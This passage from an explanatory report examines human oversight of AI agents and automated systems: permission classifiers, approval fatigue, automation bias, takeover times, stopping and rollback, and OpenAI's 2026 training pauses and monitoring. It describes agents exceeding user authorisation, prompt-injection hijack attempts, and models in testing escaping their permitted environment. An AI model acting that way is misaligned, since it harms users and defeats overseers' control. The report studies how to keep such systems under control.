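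The result would be very different if the person could overrule the classifier's blocks. Only the 137 commands that both refused, or 13.0%, would have stayed blocked, assuming the testers made the same choices. The real figure would probably be higher, because a warning from the classifier would make people look harder. Still, letting a person overrule the classifier can remove protection as well as add it.

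Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. Even at the start, people approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. Some may have assumed, correctly, that no command could do real damage in a test environment. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. It gives no false-alarm rates for this experiment, which matter because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous commands. Willison (2026), an outside developer, accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

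Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had real projects at stake, but the comparison was not randomised. Manual sessions may have contained riskier work, because Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes by hand.

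Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with planted instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks off, so most of the protection comes from the models themselves.

### A test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) got a much worse result when they tested the earlier version in April 2026. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but its exact scope often was not. In one, the user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job" on a system that also held other people's similar jobs. The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0%.

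This is partly because auto mode exempts edits to project files from the classifier's checks, and these edits made up more than a third of the changes. Of the actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

The two studies measure different abilities. Anthropic's testers and classifier had to recognise a command whose danger was clear from the command itself, such as one that deletes every booking on Friday's flights. In Ji and colleagues' test, the command was often ordinary and only its target was wrong, as when an agent cancels booking K7Q3 instead of K7Q2. An approver has to know whose booking each one is to catch that mistake, and this information is usually in the tool results, which the classifier doesn't read.

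Ji and colleagues say their figure can't be compared with Anthropic's earlier 17%. Anthropic collected cases in which agents had overstepped during real work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. An airline can't take its own miss rate from any of these figures, because the rate depends on how many of its agent's errors are of each kind. The test also doesn't show that people would do better, since nobody gave them the same requests. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a destructive command would discard unsaved work.

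### Fewer and better prompts

A classifier can select which actions a person reviews. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At the first version's error rates, the classifier would block about 8 of the 10, along with 40 harmless actions. A person could review those 48 carefully, but not all 10,000. About two dangerous actions would still go ahead unseen, so some users also require their own approval when the stakes are high. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer who checks each step by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. Other users keep control of anything the agent sends to another person.

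Fewer prompts don't guarantee better answers, though. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Each participant used one of three designs:

| Design | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
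|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model passes some actions to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person sets standing rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, but they approved them 46% of the time. The standing rules did worst because 114 of the 140 rules were "ask me", and participants then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs. They had nothing real at stake, and some of the extra actions were cheap or helpful, so some approvals may have reflected what participants wanted.

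Yan's participants still caught a far larger share of out-of-bounds actions than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action instead of commands, and more than a third of the actions they saw were out of bounds, while Anthropic's testers saw one such prompt in a long coding session. Either difference could have helped Yan's participants.

Wu and colleagues' results support showing an approver what an action will do. Their system, Caper, tries out each command in isolation, as Tether does, and gives a model a short report of the effects. They tested it on tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, and on harmless versions of the same tasks:

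| What the approving model sees | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation, command and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Better information reduced both harm and false alarms, whereas a stricter approver would normally reduce harm but raise more false alarms. The approver here was a model, so the gain is untested for people. Still, a clerk can make better use of "cancel 4 seats on Friday's 9:40 flight, no refund, cannot be undone" than of a reservation number. Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend that prompts make clear whether an action is reversible.

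Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one that people seem to take more seriously. A customer who reads "cancel Friday, then look for a seat on Saturday" can object to the order of the steps before she loses her Friday seat. But her approval covers only what the agent intends to do, and the agent may depart from the plan when a flight sells out. The software therefore has to compare each action with the plan, as Sapien does with its permitted sequences, and ask for approval again when they differ. Salerno and colleagues add that users need separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach.

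The system should block some actions without asking anyone to approve them. Anthropic calls these *hard denies*, and they include sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination. The classifier is designed never to approve them, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. In Yan's simulation, a "never" rule for private data would have stopped both unrequested readings of messages and bank records without blocking anything the task needed, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. An airline that can state such a rule exactly can enforce it with a fixed gate.

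### Whether a classifier's approval is human oversight

Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight requires human activity, so a classifier's approval doesn't count, although ISO/IEC would accept the classifier as a controller.

Wang, Li and Tian argue that people can't be removed from these decisions. Users' requests are imprecise, and the missing information may exist only in the user's head. No model, however capable, can work out from "sort out my Friday flight" whether the customer would rather lose $200 or travel a day late. A model that judges another model may also be manipulated by the same planted text. They add that none of the 21 systems they examined in April 2026 relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. That argument is weaker now that auto mode is a default, although auto mode still returns to the user after repeated blocks. *How Agents Ask for Permission*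 (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and finds sizable gaps in transparency and user control.

The case for counting auto mode as oversight is that someone who approves 50 commands without reading them isn't exercising control either. With a classifier, people can still write the rules, examine what it blocked and stop the agent. The *Singapore Consensus* summarises Anthropic usage data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

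If people really do those things, these arguments support calling the whole arrangement human oversight, but they don't make an individual approval a human one. An airline that promises a person will approve every cancellation breaks that promise if it uses a classifier instead, even if the classifier makes fewer mistakes than the clerk it replaced.

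## Supervising a running system and taking over from it

Someone who approves a single cancellation can take her time, because the booking agent waits for her. A supervisor usually has to notice a problem, understand it, decide whether to step in, and act while the agent keeps working. She may watch for hours in which nothing goes wrong. Most of the research on this job comes from factories, cockpits and cars, where people supervised machines long before language models existed.

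### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined process plants and flight decks. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators watch the machine and take over when it fails, which is hard for someone who no longer runs the process.

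Taking over from an automated system is hard partly because unused skills fade. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only monitored for a long time may have become a beginner again, yet has to take over just when the process is going wrong. The first supervisors of automated plants had experience running them by hand, but their successors would not.

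Operators also need a mental picture of what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop one. An operator who takes over in response to an alarm has to act without it.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to monitor the system, but it's unclear who will notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

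### Situation awareness, automation bias and complacency

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Psychologists tested its importance by automating a navigation task with an expert system and then making the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared several ways of dividing a control task between person and machine. People benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, but they then found it harder to recover after the machine failed.

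*Automation bias* is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of checking other information. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and had to respond to 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were.

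Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. They guessed that the aid was right about 81% of the time, but the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its accuracy doesn't explain these errors.

The aid still improved their total score:

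| Correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the others. It therefore did more good than harm only if a mistake on one of the other events was less than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary one. That may be true of routine rebookings, but a system's rare failures are often its most harmful.

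Doctors show a similar pattern. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments in MRI scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

*Complacency* means checking a machine less after it has worked well for a while. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, some of which it missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant-reliability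 groups were substantially worse than the others at catching the routine's failures.

The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently. This is consistent with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because the sessions lasted only 30 minutes. The result suggests that an airline should not ask a supervisor to watch the agent and answer the phone at the same time.

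### The steps of a takeover

Suppose the booking agent starts cancelling valid reservations while the supervisor is talking to a passenger. Five things have to happen before she controls the situation.

The first is an *alert*. Bainbridge recommended sound for events that people must notice quickly, and warned that a mass of flashing lights would confuse them. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too large to correct. An agent that retries every failed call without reporting it can hide faults in the same way.

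The supervisor then has to turn her *attention* to the alert, which means breaking off her conversation and looking at the screen. *Understanding* it often takes the longest. Forty cancellations in ten minutes could be an error or the correct response to a closed airport, and she needs to see the reasons for them to tell which.

The next step is *engagement* of the controls. If she takes over only the approval queue, cancellations that have already left it will go through, so she may need the suspend button as well. The last step is *confirmation* that the handover worked. Pilots do this aloud, with one saying "you have control" and the other answering "I have control". Without this exchange, both pilots may steer or neither may. The supervisor similarly needs a display that shows the agent has stopped and lists any calls still in progress.

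### How long drivers take

Partly automated cars provide the best measurements of these steps. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control at 70 miles per hour when there was no emergency. Drivers who had nothing else to do took between 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6 seconds. When they were busy with another task, the median rose to 6.1 seconds.

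Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent or they had practised a takeover, and more slowly when they were holding a device. In *Take over!*, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds reacted sooner but generally handled the manoeuvre worse. Takeover time measures when drivers start to act, which may be before they understand what is happening on the road.

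### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
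| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software keeps changing its classification, discarding her earlier movements each time |
| 1.2 | It identifies a likely collision, but waits one second before acting, a delay meant to prevent false alarms |
| 0.2 | It begins to slow the car and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and had cut operators from two per car to one. Prosecutors later charged the operator and not the company, although the alert came too late for anyone to respond.

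### A time budget

A handover protects someone only if it finishes before the last moment at which action can still help. For a car that must stop, that moment depends on its speed and braking. While a car brakes steadily to a halt, it covers half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time. The time available before braking must begin is therefore:

```
time available = time to impact − speed / (2 × braking rate)
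```

The Uber car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, or 19.7 metres per second, when it first detected Herzberg. If it could brake at 7 metres per second squared, the time available to start braking was 5.6 − 19.7/14, or about 4.2 seconds. The next table gives invented but plausible times for two drivers in this position, assuming the software needs one second to recognise the hazard.

| Step | Watching the road | Reading a phone |
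|---|---|---|
| Software recognises the hazard and sounds an alert | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Driver looks up | 0 s | 0.8 s |
| Driver understands the situation | 0.8 s | 2.0 s |
| Driver brakes | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Total | 2.5 s | 4.7 s |

The first driver stops with 1.7 seconds to spare. The second brakes half a second too late and hits the pedestrian at about 26 miles per hour. A louder alarm would hardly help her, because she spends most of her response time understanding the situation. In Tempe, the software identified the likely collision only 1.2 seconds ahead. Instant full braking at that point could not have stopped the car in time, but it would have cut the impact speed to below 20 miles per hour.

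Bainbridge had drawn the same conclusion about industrial plants. A failure that develops within seconds needs an automatic response, and if a reliable one is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, designers still need to allow for the time a supervisor takes to respond. If the booking agent wrongly cancels a reservation every two seconds and the supervisor needs three minutes to recognise the pattern, 90 passengers will lose their seats before she stops it.

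### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have largely designed their cars so that no human needs to take over urgently. A Waymo car brakes and steers itself, with nobody at the wheel. When it meets something it can't interpret, such as an improvised road closure, it can ask a remote assistant, who looks through its cameras and answers a question or suggests a path. Waymo's chief safety officer told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that these assistants give guidance but don't drive the cars remotely. The car can wait for an answer, so a slow response usually delays the trip without making it less safe.

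The wait can still become a problem when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars reached junctions where the traffic lights were out. The software could treat these as four-way stops, but it often requested confirmation first. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked traffic.

A small excess of requests is enough to cause this. Suppose 50 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they handle 100 a minute. If 150 requests arrive every minute, 1,000 cars will be waiting after 20 minutes, and the next car will wait ten minutes for an answer. A company that plans for the average number of requests will therefore have too few assistants when all its cars need help at once.

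### Overseeing decisions about people

A judge reading a risk score has far more time than a driver, but may have no better way to tell when the machine is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. He found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies expect.

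Green cites experiments and records of real decisions. In experiments, algorithmic advice could make laypeople's predictions more accurate, but the participants were usually wrong about when to depart from it. In simulated pretrial and sentencing decisions, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

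Explanations do not reliably solve the problem, because they can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. However, staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

Frequently overruling an algorithm can make decisions worse, though some of the guidance in Green's survey treats frequent agreement with it as a sign that nobody is really overseeing it. Suppose an algorithm gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer reverses 20 of them at random. On average, she will undo 16 correct decisions and fix 4 wrong ones, leaving 68 correct. Her reversals help only if the algorithm was wrong in more than half of the cases she picks.

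Green's second criticism is that oversight policies make flawed tools look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some decisions, and then it has to be good enough to do so. Such policies also shift blame to the person nearest the decision. After a false facial recognition match led to a man's arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed careless investigators, although the department's leaders had chosen a system that the chief said was wrong 96% of the time.

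Green would require an agency to justify in writing that an algorithm suits the decision, and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. His criticism applies to people who check individual outputs as they come up, and much less to reviews of many decisions together, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. Some overrides are also hard to classify as errors, because a judge has to weigh things that a prediction of rearrest leaves out.

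### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what a person would need in order to reduce a system's risks. They give four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the system, the risk and the available interventions to choose well, though she doesn't need perfect knowledge.
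- *Self-control*: she can decide on an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a job too dull to hold anyone's attention may prevent.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other three conditions and use them to do harm.

Sterz and colleagues treat the first three together as the conditions for moral responsibility. On their account, an effective overseer is morally responsible for reducing the risk and intends to reduce it. Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the system.

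The conditions help to identify what was missing when oversight failed. The operator in Tempe had working brakes, but while she looked at her phone she knew little about what was happening on the road. A judge with full authority to ignore a risk score may have no way to tell when it is wrong. Telling either of them that the final decision is theirs would not solve these problems. In a hiring experiment that BrainFacts describes, reminding people of their responsibility didn't help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did. Sterz and colleagues add that accountability can backfire, since an overseer who must write a report after every override may leave a wrong decision in place.

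*Don't blame me* (2026) offers some experimental support for linking oversight with responsibility. Participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally linked to its crash, than those who had one. These feelings don't measure how well anyone prevented crashes. The fourth condition, good intentions, is the hardest to build into a system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop an overseer with bad intentions, but suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

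### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to language-model agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Experienced developers who supervise coding agents save time with shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also do less of the work that would keep their judgement sharp.

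They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies may use approvals as evidence that an agent did well and train the next version on them. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident, simplified summaries, which are harder to question and lead to more careless approvals.

The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the slogan implies. Mitchell and colleagues cite reviews that link heavy AI use to poorer critical thinking, a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts of boredom. Few of these people were overseeing agents, and brain connectivity during essay writing doesn't measure the ability to catch an agent's mistakes. A direct test would follow supervisors for months and regularly measure how many errors they catch and how well they do the task unaided.

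Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, whose support varies:

| Remedy | Example at the airline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | A clerk records her own decision before seeing the agent's | Experiments show less over-reliance, but users may dislike it |
| Better-designed decisions | The agent presents related changes together | Yan found that fewer prompts alone did not improve answers |
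| Monitoring the overseer | The airline plants known errors and counts how many she catches | Measures attention directly; some other proposed measures are new and untested |
| Training and practice | Clerks regularly rebook passengers by hand | Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it |
| Breaks and rotation | Supervisors change tasks during a shift | Fits the studies of vigilance and complacency |
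| Job design | Nobody rewards a supervisor for speed of approval | Mostly an argument from incentives |

Planted errors are the most contentious of these. Bainbridge thought that artificially raising a computer's failure rate was a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. Yet in the complacency experiment, people caught more failures when the machine's reliability varied. An airline could limit the loss of trust by telling supervisors that some errors are tests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge the overseers' performance.

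They consider the objection that people will adapt, as users did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts, and its supervisor has to follow a plan as it unfolds. They think that better explanations and logs would help, but that no interface would eliminate a supervisor's fatigue after a long shift.

### Dividing the work

Most of these failures occur when a person has to check a machine that is usually right. Defenders of human involvement reply that people and machines make different mistakes, so dividing the work better could let them outperform either alone. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and consider it more demanding than handover or error detection.

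Sterz and colleagues give an example that uses *conformal prediction*, in which a model outputs a set of possible answers instead of one. The airline could use this method to sort customers' messages. It would take 1,000 past messages that staff have labelled correctly and check the probability the model gave each correct label. Suppose that probability was at least 0.12 for 95% of the messages. For each new message, the software then keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.12. If only "change flight" remains, the agent goes ahead. If "change flight" and "cancel" both remain, a clerk chooses between them.

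On some tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they could choose only from such a set of labels. The clerk can focus on ambiguous messages, and she can't mistakenly choose a label the model has ruled out. But about 5% of sets will be missing the correct label, so she can't choose it. If a set contains only one label and it is wrong, no clerk sees the message. The 95% figure also holds only while new messages resemble the old ones, so a strike or a new fare could invalidate it.

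Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people alone outperformed the AI, and to worsen results where the AI alone was better. For the airline, this favours giving clerks the questions they know more about than the agent, such as whether a bereaved passenger deserves an exception, and leaving fare calculations to software.

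## Stopping, overriding and undoing

When the booking agent starts cancelling valid reservations, the supervisor can let it run, slow it down, take away one of its powers, hand its work to something simpler or switch it off. Her best choice depends on how sure she is that something is wrong and on what the agent is in the middle of doing.

### Degrees of intervention

| Intervention | At the airline | What it leaves unsolved |
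|---|---|---|
| Slow | Allow five cancellations a minute | Wrongful cancellations continue at a lower rate |
| Restrict a capability | Remove the cancellation function but keep flight search | The agent may cause trouble with its other tools |
| Pause | Hold all new actions and save the agent's place | Half-finished bookings stay half-finished |
| Switch to a fallback | Send customers to clerks or a simple web form | The fallback serves fewer customers |
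| Shut down | End the program and withdraw its credentials | Someone has to find out which tasks it left incomplete |
| Roll back | Restore cancelled bookings, or reinstall last week's version | Some effects have spread beyond the database |

A rate limit reduces the harm from a fault before anyone notices it. If an airline's system wrongly makes 30 cancellations a minute and a supervisor takes three minutes to recognise the pattern, 90 passengers would be affected. A limit of five cancellations a minute would reduce that to 15. The same limit would delay genuine cancellations during a snowstorm, so the airline might raise it on such days and watch the system more closely.

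Suspending an agent can be worth the cost even when the alarm is probably false. Suppose a faulty agent makes 30 wrongful cancellations a minute, each costing the airline $200. If the alarm is real, letting the agent run during a three-minute investigation costs $18,000. Suspending it for those three minutes costs $500 in delayed rebookings, whether the alarm is real or not. The supervisor should suspend first if the chance of a real fault is above 500/18,000, or about 2.8%. This assumes that suspending the agent does no other damage, which isn't always true.

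### Why "off" can be dangerous

If a driverless car stops in the middle lane of a motorway, a lorry behind may hit it. Engineers therefore aim for a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't continue its trip. The car reaches that state by performing a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*. Under the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, a car normally gives its driver at least ten seconds to take over before it starts this manoeuvre, and is then meant to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 kilometres an hour, it travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds and another 160 while braking. Its sensors, steering and brakes have to keep working until it stops.

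An automated car's safety manoeuvre can be wrong for the situation. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software then mistook the impact for a side collision and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

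A trading program has no safe place to stop, as a car does at the roadside. A program may buy $10 million of shares and plan to sell futures contracts a moment later to offset the risk. If someone switches it off between the two steps, the firm owns the shares without the protection, and a 3% fall in their price costs it $300,000. The unprotected shares are an *open position*, and the firm needs a person or another program to close it.

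Even a protective pause can disrupt the systems around it. During an outage of about 30 minutes, customers' requests to several OpenAI models slowed down or failed. OpenAI traced the outage to an interaction between the automated systems that allocate computing capacity to its models. A circuit breaker had earlier paused some of those systems' scheduling operations as a precaution.

### Checkpoints and compensating transactions

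A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a program's state from which the program can resume. Restoring it doesn't undo what the program has since done elsewhere. If the booking agent charged a customer's card after its last checkpoint, the restored agent has no record of the charge and may repeat it. Payment services prevent this with an *idempotency key*, a unique number attached to each request. The agent saves the number before sending the request. If it sends the same number again, the service returns the first result instead of making a second charge.

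A rebooking can involve the airline, a bank and an email service, and no single all-or-nothing transaction covers all three. The usual remedy is a *compensating transaction*, a new step that counteracts a completed one. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described chains of such steps in 1987 and called them sagas. A rebooking might look like this:

```
1  hold the Saturday seat         undo: release it
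2  charge the $80 difference      undo: refund $80
3  cancel the Friday seat         undo: only if nobody has bought it
4  email the new ticket           undo: none; send a correction
```

If the agent stops after step 2, the software undoes the steps in reverse order, refunding the $80 and then releasing the seat. The customer is back where she started, except that she waits a few days for her money. If the agent stops after step 3, finishing is safer than undoing because the Friday seat may already belong to someone else, so a fallback program or a clerk should send the ticket. Designers therefore put the step they can't reliably undo as late as possible, with any human approval just before it.

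Actions can often be reversed only for a limited time. The airline can restore a cancelled booking until it resells the seat, so it could keep every cancelled seat off sale for an hour. Staff could then reverse wrongful cancellations if they detected the fault and stopped the agent within the hour, but some seats would go unsold. A delay like this can't reverse an injury or the disclosure of a passenger list that the agent has emailed to a stranger. The airline depends on gates and approvals to prevent such harms, because stopping the agent afterwards only limits how many more occur.

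### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

For decades, stock markets have had to stop automated systems. The best-known failure was at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, set out the causes in a 2013 order.

Knight Capital installed new order-routing software on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using years before, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched that function on. The old function no longer tracked whether it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million.

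Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, technicians looked for the cause while the router kept running. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse because the old version was incompatible with the current settings, so the old function was activated on those servers too.

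Knight was still exposed to losses after it stopped the router. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and in other stocks it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned. If prices had moved a further 1% against it in both groups of stocks, it would have lost over $66 million. The exchanges cancelled trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved the most, and Knight had to close its positions in the rest by trading.

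The SEC's market access rule already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. A working limit would have blocked orders within the first moments, without anyone having to understand the fault.

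EU rules in force since 2018 also require pre-trade limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages. They require a kill function too, so that a trading firm can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders at every venue. At Knight, a kill function would have stopped new trades from adding to the losses, but it would not have undone the billions of dollars of trades that had already gone through. Pre-trade limits are therefore more valuable, and the kill function is for faults that they fail to catch.

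### Halting a whole market

A market circuit breaker halts trading for everyone at the same time. In the US, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it is late in the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows why it matters who pauses trading. As prices plunged, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the main share-index futures contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover. Meanwhile, many firms' trading programs had paused automatically because prices looked abnormal. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

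A halt that people can see coming may also change their behaviour. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. It closed the market early on two of its first four trading days, and China then suspended it. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before the halt locked them in. Prices might have fallen anyway, so the episode doesn't prove that the halt caused the rush.

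### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July and September 2026, AI models in testing at OpenAI got outside their permitted environment. After the July incident, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let jobs resume one at a time as it checked them. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones.

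OpenAI's second reason for the August pause was that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which its own policy committed it to pausing development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. At about the same time, Anthropic argued that its safeguards meant it did not need to pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's decision, but The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports her view that a pause should last until a laboratory meets a safety standard, not for a fixed time.

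OpenAI had written a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe, for the training run it paused in September. Its assumptions included that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company's decision to pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted on 1 October without internet access. The model involved did not resume training, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, and OpenAI planned to use a new run instead.

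Between the pauses, OpenAI expanded its monitoring. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the monitored output. It has not disclosed what share of its total computing goes to that output, but if the share were a quarter, the overhead would be about 5% of the total.

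### The 35-second halt

In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives its maximum delay as 35 seconds from the decision to stop a job until the models produce no more output for it. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes the mechanism:

1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room and receives a unique identifier.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
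3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
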